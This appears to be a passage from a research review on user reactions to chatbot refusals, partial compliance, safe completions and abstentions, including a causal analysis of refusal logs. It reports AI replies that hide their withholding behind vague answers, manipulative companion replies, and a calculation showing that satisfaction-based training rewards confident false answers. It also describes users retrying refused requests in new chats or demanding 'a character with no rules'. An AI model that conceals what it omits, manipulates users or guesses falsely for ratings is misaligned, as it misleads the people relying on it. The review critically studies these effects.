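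Participants were also only playing the motives they were given, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm that participants stayed in character. Anyone who didn't was rating replies to an ordinary question, which would make the two motives look more alike than they are. Participants playing a fraudster also didn't need the answer to commit fraud, so a real fraudster might be much less satisfied with a vague reply than the 4.1 for partial compliance suggests.

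### Whether partial compliance relies on concealment

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They told GPT-4o to leave out any statement that it was refusing part of the request. They compare this strategy to how people stay polite in awkward situations. The comparison has some merit, because a vague answer avoids accusing the user, and the general information may be all that an innocent user needs.

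The objection to partial compliance is that it misleads people. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets only a general paragraph about the factors that affect drug interactions. They may conclude that no specific warning applies. After a blunt refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere. If raters like partial compliance because they don't notice the omission, its high ratings are a poor reason to use it.

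One of two relevant survey questions asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request. Compared with full compliance, participants rated direct refusals 4.18 points lower, explanations 3.39, redirections 3.13 and partial compliance only 1.34. So on average, they noticed that something was missing from the partial answers. But the average would be about the same if a third of participants noticed the vagueness and rated partial compliance like a direct refusal, while the rest took it for a full answer.

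On the other question, raters scored how transparent the chatbot seemed in deciding what to disclose. Partial compliance scored 4.41, slightly above refusals that gave a reason and far above direct refusals, which scored 2.72. Partial compliance is the only one of the four withholding strategies that hides the decision to withhold, so a rater who understood what had happened should have scored it at or near the bottom.

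Many participants may not have realised that the chatbot had held anything back. Or they may have rated replies as transparent because they liked them, since transparency ratings tended to rise and fall with satisfaction. Either way, a good transparency score does not mean that partial compliance is transparent.

Researchers could help settle this by adding a sentence such as "I've left out the specific details" to half of the same partial answers. If the ratings held up, raters must have valued the general information, whereas a sharp drop would mean they had been rewarding concealment. Redirection is the closest comparison in the existing data. It scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction, but it offers related information rather than a general version of what the user wanted.

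### Safe completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give something similar to partial compliance, using a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a high level, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. If a user asks how car thieves work, for example, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions.

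During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In an invented example, a dangerous answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ earns 0, a curt refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and a safe overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6. The model therefore scores higher by giving whatever help it safely can than by refusing curtly.

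The honesty objection applies to only some safe completions. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite pyrotechnic material remotely. GPT-5 says it won't give them, explains why, and suggests safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. Zheng and colleagues would class this as an open refusal, and OpenAI's helpfulness score also gives credit for transparent refusals. But a reply can score well just by doing much of what the user asked, so a high-level answer can earn the reward without mentioning what it leaves out.

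Yuan and colleagues used human reviewers and automated graders to compare safe completions with refusal training. They found that safe completions were substantially more helpful, and safer on dual-use prompts, which have legitimate purposes but could also assist harm. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect a better underlying model. The automated graders scored replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The researchers averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so a dangerous answer could not raise a model's score.

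This is evidence that reviewers, like Zheng and colleagues' participants, value partial help, though it comes from the company that developed the method. It does not isolate the effect of wording, because the two kinds of training also change how much information the replies contain. A more recent technique, *ALTSTEER* (2026), keeps the refusal explicit and steers the model towards adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. That avoids the honesty objection, but it also loses any benefit partial compliance gets from not sounding like a refusal.

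### The reasons models give

Zheng and colleagues treat explanation as a single strategy, but explanations can differ in where they place the blame. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals using ideas from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Researchers in that field describe a refusal as a threat to the other person's "face", the self-image they present to others. People usually soften this threat by apologising, hedging or making excuses.

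Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the 3,200 replies. GPT-5.5's label for the reason for refusing matched the human label in 72 of 77 test cases. The models did not comply in 77% of the replies. The examples below are invented replies to a request to read a partner's private messages.

| Reason | Example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | "Reading someone's messages without consent is a serious violation of their privacy." | 70% |
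| None | "I can't help with that." | 23% |
| Policy | "My guidelines don't allow me to help with that." | 6% |
| Lack of ability | "I have no way of getting into a phone." | 1% |

Bare refusals, which raters like least, seem to be becoming less common. Of the models, only GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all older, usually refused this way. Newer models tend to give a reason, as raters prefer, but the reason is usually that the request is wrong, and they rarely soften it. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. Many models instead offer to help with something else (55% of refusals) or provide an alternative (39%).

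The decline in apologies may matter less than it seems. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbot refusals tend to pass moral judgement even when they open with an apology. Expressions of concern can do the same. When a user asked one model how to paralyse someone with a knife, it declined and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were thinking of harming others. Li and colleagues point out that such sympathy implies that the user is ill.

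Li and colleagues analysed what models write but did not ask anyone to rate it. Pasch's votes offer some evidence that blame lowers ratings. If it does, Zheng and colleagues' average of 2.84 for explained refusals may combine quite different ratings for reasons that fault the user and reasons that don't.

### Refusals of people seeking support

A refusal that blames the user could do the most harm when that person is already ashamed or in distress. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm still presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgemental attitude.

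In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated their psychological impact on a seven-point scale from "Extremely Harmful" to "Extremely Helpful". Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and users' ratings averaged 3.64. The samples are small and the ratings vary widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The accounts also came from news stories and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences, so the averages may make refusals look worse than they usually are.

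Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot first told her it couldn't discuss something, but she had come to prefer these "hard" refusals to "soft" ones, in which the chatbot steers the conversation elsewhere. She said soft refusals might feel gentler to newcomers, but they were camouflaged, which made it hard for regular users to work out what was going on. With a hard refusal, she knew that something she had said had triggered it.

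This is only one person's view, but it exposes a weakness in the case for partial compliance. Regular users have time to learn what evasive replies look like, and may then start to doubt the chatbot's ordinary answers too. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw each strategy only once, so their ratings can't reflect that doubt.

The same woman liked a message in which Replika, a companion chatbot, apologised and said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. This wording blames the system rather than the user. But it is misleading if the real reason is a rule and the chatbot isn't learning anything. A truthful version would then say that the company doesn't allow the chatbot to discuss the subject. Li and colleagues found this kind of reason in only 6% of refusals.

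Blameless wording also doesn't help if the refusal fails to address what the user meant. Another user told the chatbot that alcohol made him more tired than it did when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising, since he already knew he could see a doctor, and said he would have preferred the chatbot to ask what he meant. Generic advice like this may be one reason redirection did no better than explanation in Zheng and colleagues' study.

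The timing of a rating also matters. Tang and colleagues asked participants to judge the effects of each refusal over the first few hours and then over days or longer. Ratings averaged 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. These were mostly guesses about other people's experiences, but one interviewee had been through something similar. When ChatGPT told him to seek help, he was angry and sad, and felt that he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought it had done the right thing. A survey straight after the reply, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, would have recorded only his first reaction.

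## What users do after a refusal

Users may keep chatting after a refusal they rated poorly, or leave after one they politely rated well. A company can't tell which to expect from ratings of frustration and lost votes, so it also has to measure behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study on the chat platform Chai, lists several measures, including conversation length, how often users ask for a different reply, and retention (the share of users who are active a set number of days after their first conversation).

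Companies usually learn what affects user behavior through A/B tests, in which they randomly give each user one of two versions of a product. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) used this method to compare how much time users spent with different chat models. Companies rarely test refusals this way because, as Kireyev explains, they would have to let a model answer some of the risky prompts that the model normally refuses.

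Many of the businesses with the most at stake, such as companion apps, could not run the test because they rent a model from a provider and cannot adjust how readily it refuses. If they switched half their users to a laxer model, that model would also differ in style, speed and ability. A company could safely refuse harmless prompts at random, but that would measure how people react to absurd refusals.

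### Chance as a natural experiment

Kireyev's method, RAW (short for "refusal aversion in the wild"), needs only existing conversation logs. A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same one in another. In one log, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for the synopsis of a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, chance largely determined which conversation got the synopsis.

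RAW depends on how often this happens. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. At a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the wording is), between 13% and 24% of prompts drew different kinds of reply across five attempts, such as a refusal once and a full answer the next time. Most prompts drew the same kind of reply every time, and some of the apparent changes were probably labelling errors by the LLM judge.

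The prompts that were sometimes refused and sometimes answered tended to be borderline. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while the few prompts about self-harm were the most stable. RAW's best evidence therefore comes from requests that a model could plausibly either refuse or answer. If a model always refuses a certain kind of prompt, the log contains no answered version to compare with the refusals.

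In RAW, each conversation is one observation, with three ingredients:

- **Treatment ($T$)** is 1 if the model's first response is a refusal and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge decides which it is.
- **Outcome ($Y$)** is 1 if the user then sends another message and 0 otherwise.
- **Covariates ($X$)** describe the user's first prompt. They consist of an embedding, which represents the meaning of the prompt as 1,024 numbers, and a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool.

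Kireyev analyses only prompts with a risk score above 0.01. This threshold is so low that the "risky" prompts include many harmless ones, such as a multiple-choice question about a facial nerve.

The quantity of interest is the effect of refusing on the conversations in which the model actually refused:

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

$Y(1)$ is whether the user would continue after a refusal, and $Y(0)$ is whether the same user would continue after an answer. The condition $T = 1$ restricts the average to conversations with a refusal. The log contains $Y(1)$ for those conversations but not $Y(0)$, so Kireyev estimates $Y(0)$ from similar conversations in which the user got an answer.

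### Matching and the doubly robust estimator

The simplest approach is matching. For each refusal, Kireyev looks for a conversation in which the same model answered a nearly identical prompt with a similar risk score, then compares what the two users did. But most refusals have no close match. For Vicuna-13b, an open model, 537 refusals produced only 61 pairs.

Kireyev's main estimates use a doubly robust estimator, which can draw on the whole log. It combines predictions, based on the prompt, of how likely the user is to continue after an answer and how likely the model is to refuse. An invented log of 200 conversations shows how it works.

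| Prompts | Refusals | Users who continued | Answers | Users who continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Harsh | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |

Within each kind of prompt, the share of users who continued was 10 points lower after a refusal than after an answer. The overall gap of 28 points (26% after a refusal, 54% after an answer) is misleading because harsh prompts draw most of the refusals, and people who send them tend to leave early whatever the model does.

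To correct for this, we can calculate how many users in the 100 conversations with a refusal would have continued after an answer. That is 60% of 20 plus 30% of 80, or 36 users. Only 26 continued, so refusing lowered the continuation rate by 10 percentage points.

Suppose the first prediction wrongly puts the chance of continuing after an answer to a harsh prompt at 40% instead of 30%. The expected number then rises from 36 to 44, and refusals appear to lower the continuation rate by 18 points. The error can be detected from the harsh prompts that were answered, where the prediction implies that 8 users continued but only 6 did. Because the log has four refusals for every answer to a harsh prompt, the estimator multiplies the excess of 2 by four and subtracts the resulting 8 from 44, which gives the correct figure of 36.

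If the first prediction is right but the second is wrong, the estimator applies the wrong multiplier to errors that average zero, so the estimate is still right on average. The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either prediction is wrong, but not if both are. The estimate can still be biased if $X$ omits something that affects both refusals and what users do.

### A discrepancy in the printed formula

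Write $\hat m_0$ for the predicted chance of continuing after an answer, $\hat e$ for the predicted chance of a refusal and $n_T$ for the number of refusals. The calculation above is then

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_T}\left[\sum_{\text{refusals}} (Y - \hat m_0) - \sum_{\text{answers}} \frac{\hat e}{1-\hat e}\,(Y - \hat m_0)\right]$$

In the main text of the paper, however, Kireyev prints a different formula for each conversation's contribution, where $\hat m_1$ is the predicted chance of continuing after a refusal:

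$$\hat\psi = \hat m_1 - \hat m_0 + \frac{T(Y-\hat m_1)}{\hat e} - \frac{(1-T)(Y-\hat m_0)}{1-\hat e}$$

Averaging this over the log gives the effect over all conversations, including those in which the model answered. This effect can differ a lot from $\tau$ if refusals bother some users more than others.

A worked example in an appendix suggests that Kireyev used the right formula in practice. It follows one of the users who asked for the cartoon synopsis, got a refusal and left. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 0.293, and the model refused in 16.32% of the conversations in that log. The conversation's contribution is

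$$\frac{Y - \hat m_0}{\text{share of refusals}} = \frac{0 - 0.293}{0.1632} \approx -1.8$$

The formula in the main text would give about −0.32. The appendix version gives the average effect on refused conversations only, even though Kireyev averages it over all 36,410 conversations. Dividing by the share of refusals and then by the number of conversations is the same as dividing by the number of refusals.

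Kireyev reports that this calculation reproduces the published estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, −13.39 points. It also matches the standard method in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), which does not require $\hat m_1$ to estimate the effect on the treated. The formula in the main text therefore looks like a write-up error, and the results can be read as effects on refused conversations.

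### How many users leave

Kireyev applied RAW to 15 models in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a research demo where people try out models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. For WildChat, Kireyev analysed a sample of general traffic and a larger sample of risky prompts. Some models appear in more than one of these three datasets, giving 19 combinations of model and dataset, or "cells".

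Thirteen cells passed Kireyev's precision tests. Most of the others failed because they had too few refusals. Llama-2-13b-chat instead had too few answers for comparison, because it refused 68% of risky prompts.

In seven of the 13 cells, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued. Kireyev does not list the underlying rates, but they follow from the estimates and an appendix on labelling errors:

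| Model and dataset | Continued after a refusal | Expected after an answer | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 16.5% | 33.9% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 14.1% | 27.5% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 17.7% | 29.6% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 21.3% | 31.1% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
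| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 10.5% | 18.1% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 22.5% | 29.6% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 7.1% | 10.0% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |

The loss of 2.9 points is larger than it sounds because only 10% of those GPT-4o users would have stayed anyway. Refusals therefore drove away 29% of the users who would have continued. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the proportion was about half.

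They also weaken one of Kireyev's arguments. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 on the risky sample, which Kireyev takes as evidence that the size of the loss depends on the users as well as the model. As a proportion of those who would have continued, the losses are 42% and 29%, a much smaller difference. The confidence intervals for the two effects also overlap. The intervals for the three versions of GPT-4 overlap too, so the apparent improvement from 17.4 to 9.8 points could be due to chance.

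The other six cells show no distinguishable effect, but not all of them are evidence that refusals are harmless. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is −0.2 points, which looks precise. But by the same arithmetic, fewer than 2% of the users it refused would have continued after an answer, so the loss could not have reached 2 points. For GPT-4o mini on risky prompts, the interval runs from −11.5 to +1.8 points, which is compatible with a large loss.

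One of the six is the original Llama-13b, a base model, which has not been trained to behave as an assistant. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models sometimes refuse, though less often than chat models. Kireyev found an effect of +0.3 points for Llama-13b and suggests that refusals may have a negative effect because of safety training. One base model is too little evidence for this, particularly as the result depends on which judge labels the refusals. With a second automated judge, the estimate became −2.4 points and was statistically significant.

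### Staying to try again

The clearest sign that users stay to retry a refused request comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its refusals appeared to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue, although the interval is very wide. Kireyev had a language model classify what those users did next. Of all the follow-ups, 41% were empty messages. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the model often then produced what it had just refused. Among the follow-ups with text, 78% repeated the refused request or escalated it, for instance by telling the model to play a character with no rules.

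Across the 13 cells, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal rephrased or retried the request, and 20% tried to break the model's rules. Kireyev argues that the estimates are therefore conservative, because many of the users who stayed were only pressuring the model. If so, refusals reduce the number of satisfied users by more than the estimates show.

That follows only if users who stay after an answer are more satisfied, which is plausible but not certain. Complaints made up 8% of messages after refusals and 1% after answers, which supports Kireyev. But 83% of messages after answers repeated or refined the previous request, and these included both satisfied users asking for more and dissatisfied users asking again. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi annotated 34 longer WildChat conversations and found feedback on the model's first reply in 30 of them. They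 found that positive feedback was rare and that refusals were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. The typical dissatisfied user in these logs had therefore received a poor answer rather than a refusal.

### Leaving to try again

A user who leaves the conversation may not have given up. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, traced how WildChat users revised their requests for stories. When a user revised an earlier prompt, the earlier version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Many of these users apparently open a new chat for every attempt.

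Among sensitive story prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. Deshmukh and colleagues also looked at users who had retried both in the same conversation and in a new one. These users got past the refusal 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one.

RAW counts a user who abandons a conversation after a refusal as having left, even if they continue another conversation. In one of Kireyev's matched pairs, someone at a single network address submitted the same question twice in a month. They abandoned the conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo refused and continued the one in which it answered, so the company did not lose the user. In the three largest WildChat cells, between 77% and 84% of matched pairs came from a single address.

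Kireyev also matched conversations across different addresses, and the effects for both versions of GPT-4 Turbo remained negative and significant, so repeat users don't explain the whole result. But a user in one of these new pairs could also have moved to another chat, so "disengagement" is still too strong a word. Kireyev acknowledges that RAW measures loss within a conversation, not loss of customers.

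Long conversations are a poor guide to whether people come back. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the older chatbot Zo, found that the people with the longest sessions had fewer sessions overall. To measure lost customers, a company would have to follow each account for weeks after a refusal, and neither public collection makes that easy.

### Leaving because the job is done

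*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that a transcript often cannot show whether a user left satisfied or gave up. OpenAI has said of ChatGPT that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". Some users who leave after an answer are satisfied, but probably few who leave after a refusal are. RAW treats all users who leave alike, so it could show no difference between refusing and answering even if refusals made many more people unhappy.

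Companies can also increase continued use by manipulating users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested manipulative replies to users who were saying goodbye, such as appeals to guilt or hints of a secret. These replies increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. They also made people more inclined to quit the app. A developer who trained a model only to keep people talking could end up rewarding such replies.

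A user's departure doesn't show whether the refusal was right. If someone leaves after the model declines to help with a crime, the refusal may have worked. If the request was for a silly cartoon synopsis, the company has probably annoyed a customer needlessly. Kireyev's estimates combine these cases. Separate estimates for requests that independent reviewers considered harmless would show how much of the loss comes from needless refusals.

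### Whether something else explains the effect

RAW is most convincing when the two prompts are identical, because little except chance can then explain why the model refused only one of them. When Kireyev matched only nearly verbatim prompts, the loss was still 11.7 points for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. For the January 2024 version, it was only 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

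When prompts are similar but not identical, a small difference in wording might affect both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. For example, someone who includes a subtle trick to get round the rules may be more likely to trigger a refusal and also more determined to continue. Kireyev uses a sensitivity bound, $\Gamma$, to calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to account for the result.

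Each matched pair contains one conversation with a refusal and one with an answer. If the two do not differ in any hidden way, each was equally likely to be the one with the refusal. If $\Gamma = 3$, a hidden factor could have made the odds of a refusal up to three times higher for one of them, giving it up to a 75% chance of being the one refused. Kireyev increases $\Gamma$ until the result is no longer statistically significant. A result that is still significant at $\Gamma = 3$ counts as strong, and six of the 13 cells meet that standard with at least one matching method.

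A high value on this test does not rule out a hidden factor that explains most of the effect. When Kireyev matches prompts only by their risk score, GPT-4o mini on general traffic has an effect of −13.1 points and one of the highest values, 4.94. Once Kireyev accounts for the meaning of the prompts, which was in effect the hidden factor, the doubly robust estimate is only −1.0 points and no longer significant.

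Only three of the seven significant effects reach 3 points when Kireyev matches prompts by meaning as well as risk: those for GPT-4 from March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and GPT-4o on general traffic. The effect for Vicuna-13b is the weakest of the seven, because it falls below 2 points and loses significance both with the closer matching and with the second judge.

### Older logs and softer refusals

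The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and the WildChat ones end in July 2025. The newest model in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, and the largest effects come from far older versions of GPT-4. Both collections also attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

Newer models may also be harder to study in this way if they give partial help instead of a flat refusal, because RAW requires every response to be classed as either a refusal or compliance. *WildGuard* (2024), the tool that Kireyev used as the second judge, counts a reply as a refusal if it helps with part of a request and declines the rest, but not if it attempts the task with a warning. The two judges agreed on 89% of first responses overall. But of the GPT-4o mini responses on general traffic that Kireyev had counted as refusals, WildGuard classed 82% as compliance.

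The wording of a refusal may affect users' behaviour as well as ratings. Kireyev divided refusals by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at their median length, 349 characters. The rate at which people continued the conversation fell by 16.6 points after shorter refusals and by 9.6 points after longer ones. The intervals overlap, and the prompts that drew short refusals may have differed from the others, so this is only weak evidence that a fuller refusal keeps more people in the conversation.

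## Abstentions compared with wrong answers

A refusal usually takes the place of an answer that does what the user asked, but when a model abstains because it doesn't know, the alternative may be a confident false answer. We therefore can't conclude much from a low score for an abstention until we know how raters score false answers. Nahar and colleagues measured ratings of both abstentions and false answers in the same experiment.

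### How the experiment worked

Nahar and colleagues recruited 599 people in the United States in February 2026. Each participant read 18 questions, one at a time, and rated an AI response to each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a published test that covers many popular misconceptions, for example about what happens if you swallow gum or whether brown sugar is healthier than white. The researchers left out politics, religion and other polarizing or obscure topics.

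GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true and false answers to the questions, each two short sentences long. They made each false answer by changing something important in the true one while keeping it believable. One question was whether US lawyers can lie for a client. The true answer was that strict ethical rules forbid it, and the false one was that lawyers can sometimes bend the truth and exaggerate. The researchers checked each false answer against the published answer and kept it only if two other language models agreed that it did not imply the true answer.

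Every abstention used the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question". For some participants, the sentence went on to give missing or conflicting information as the reason.

There were five groups of about 120 people. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no abstentions. In two groups abstentions were rare (two of the 18 responses), and in the other two they were frequent (four of the 18). Only one group in each pair got the reasons. Half of the remaining responses were true and half were false. Participants saw only one response to each question, so they could not directly compare a false answer with a true one or an abstention.

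### Satisfaction and perceived accuracy

Participants rated both qualities from 1 to 5, with these average results:

| Abstentions in the group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: abstentions | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Rare, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
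| Rare, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Frequent, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Frequent, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

Every group that saw abstentions rated them the least satisfying, more than a full point below false answers. Participants found false answers less satisfying than true ones and rated them about 0.8 points less accurate, so the preference for false answers over abstentions was not due to mistaking falsehoods for the truth.

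An average of 1.23 is close to the lowest possible score. At least three-quarters of those ratings must have been a 1, because any other rating is at least a point higher. The instructions had told participants that the study was about how well people judge the accuracy of AI text, which gave them good reason to think about errors, but they still gave "I'm unable to answer that question" almost no credit for avoiding one.

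Participants also estimated how confident the AI was. Their estimates averaged about 30% for abstentions, roughly 46 percentage points lower than for definite answers. They tended to be more satisfied with responses that seemed more confident, so hedged answers may also get lower ratings.

### Whether giving a reason helps

When abstentions were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When they were frequent, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional abstention more acceptable but can't make up for repeated failures to answer.

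The conclusion is plausible, but the fall from 1.91 to 1.41 is suspiciously large. Participants could not change earlier ratings, and the instructions included no information about how many abstentions to expect, so the first two explained abstentions should have scored about the same in both groups. If they averaged 1.91 in the frequent group too, the last two would have to average about 0.9 for the overall average to be 1.41, which is impossible because the lowest rating is 1. Chance differences between the groups probably exaggerated the effect of frequency.

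Repetition may also explain some of it. Participants in the rare group read each of the two reasons once, while those in the frequent group read each twice. If a stock phrase loses its appeal the second time, a more specific reason could still help a system that abstains often.

At the end of the session, participants rated their agreement with statements about abstentions in general, such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer." Those who had seen reasons were 0.33 points less negative on a five-point scale. The benefit was similar whether abstentions had been rare or frequent, which is another reason to doubt that explanations stop helping after the second one.

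### Rating a response and rating a system

Participants then rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and likable it was and whether they intended to use it again. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.28.

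Satisfaction with the individual responses did fall. The table's figures imply an average over all 18 responses of 3.38 with no abstentions, 3.13 with two unexplained abstentions and 2.91 with four. Explaining the two abstentions raised the average to 3.21, still slightly below the group with none. In all these groups, abstentions had replaced true and false answers in equal numbers. But even if two explained abstentions had replaced only false answers, the average would have been about 3.26, so a developer who maximised satisfaction with each response would still remove the abstentions.

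Ratings of the system may have held up better for several reasons. Each participant saw only one system, whereas a visitor to Chatbot Arena sees a rival's answer next to the abstention. Most responses were still answers, and in every group half of those answers were false, so a few abstentions may have made little difference to an already mixed impression. The measurement was also too imprecise to rule out a modest drop. However, developers usually train reward models on judgements of individual responses, so the harsher judgements are the ones that affect training.

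Abstaining did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate or more confident either. Nahar and colleagues had wondered whether it would, since people might trust a human adviser's other advice more if the adviser sometimes says "I don't know". They interpret the result as a sign that people do not automatically recognise caution as discernment. But the abstentions in this experiment did not reflect any discernment by the system, because the researchers had chosen where they fell. The remaining answers were true exactly half the time in every group, so trusting them more would have been a mistake.

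### Software that withheld its suggestions

Nahar and colleagues compare their finding about whole systems with an earlier study of software that withheld uncertain predictions. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) had 108 people in the UK label phrases as describing either a laptop or a jacket, while the software suggested labels. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The software always suggested the right label for clear phrases. For ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, a second group no label and a third group the wrong label.

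| Suggestion for ambiguous phrases | Ambiguous phrases labelled correctly | Performance (1–7) | Competence (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining need not damage a system's credibility. But giving wrong labels for a third of the phrases did not damage it either, so the result is weaker evidence that people tolerate abstention. Participants got no feedback, so they were unlikely to discover that the software was misleading them. Over half of the people who saw wrong labels said the suggestions had not influenced them, even though their accuracy was 27 points lower than in the group that saw none. With only about 36 people in each group,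 the study could also have missed a difference of half a point.

The two studies' results agree on ratings of whole systems, and they do not conflict on individual responses, because Papenmeier and colleagues did not ask how satisfying each missing suggestion was. The missing suggestions might not have annoyed participants much, because participants had been told beforehand that the software could not decide on some phrases, and they could still read and label those phrases themselves. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a factual question and gets "I'm unable to answer that question" has nothing to work with.

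### People who want definite answers

Nahar and colleagues expected some people to dislike abstentions more than others. They measured need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and discomfort with ambiguity. Participants rated how well six statements described them, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

The table gives the estimated gaps for people whose need for closure is one standard deviation below average, average, or one standard deviation above average.

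| Gap, in points on a five-point scale | Low need | Average need | High need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: definite answers minus abstentions | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| Satisfaction: true minus false answers | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Perceived accuracy: true minus false answers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Rating of the system: no abstentions minus some | −0.24 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Surprisingly, people with a high need for closure were no more dissatisfied with individual abstentions than other participants. The scale may have hidden a difference, because most participants gave unexplained abstentions the lowest possible rating.

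Need for closure did affect ratings of the whole system. People with a high need for closure clearly preferred the system that never abstained. People with a low need leaned towards the systems that did, although that difference could be due to chance. The near-zero gap for the average participant may therefore hide opposite preferences. A company whose users particularly want certainty could lose goodwill if its system abstains.

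People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Nahar and colleagues argue that because these people are more vulnerable to falsehoods, developers should not lower the standard for answering to please them. The differences are small, however, and people with a high need for closure still rated true answers as clearly more accurate than false ones.

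### When guessing pays

These ratings can be turned into a rule for a model that is unsure of its answer. Definite answers, averaging true and false ones, scored 1.94 points higher on satisfaction than abstentions, and true answers scored 0.75 points higher than false ones. A false answer therefore scored about 1.57 points above an abstention (1.94 minus half of 0.75), and a true answer about 2.32 points above. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing instead of abstaining changes expected satisfaction by

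$$1.57(1-p) + 2.32p = 1.57 + 0.75p$$

The gain is positive even when $p = 0$, so a model trained to maximise satisfaction should answer every question, including those it is certain to get wrong.

The two gaps come from different statistical models, and only the second includes the group that saw no abstentions. This makes little difference, because averaging the estimates from a single model gives a similar gain from guessing, 1.58 + 0.74$p$. Participants liked rare abstentions with a reason best, but even compared with those, the gain from guessing is 1.08 + 0.78$p$.

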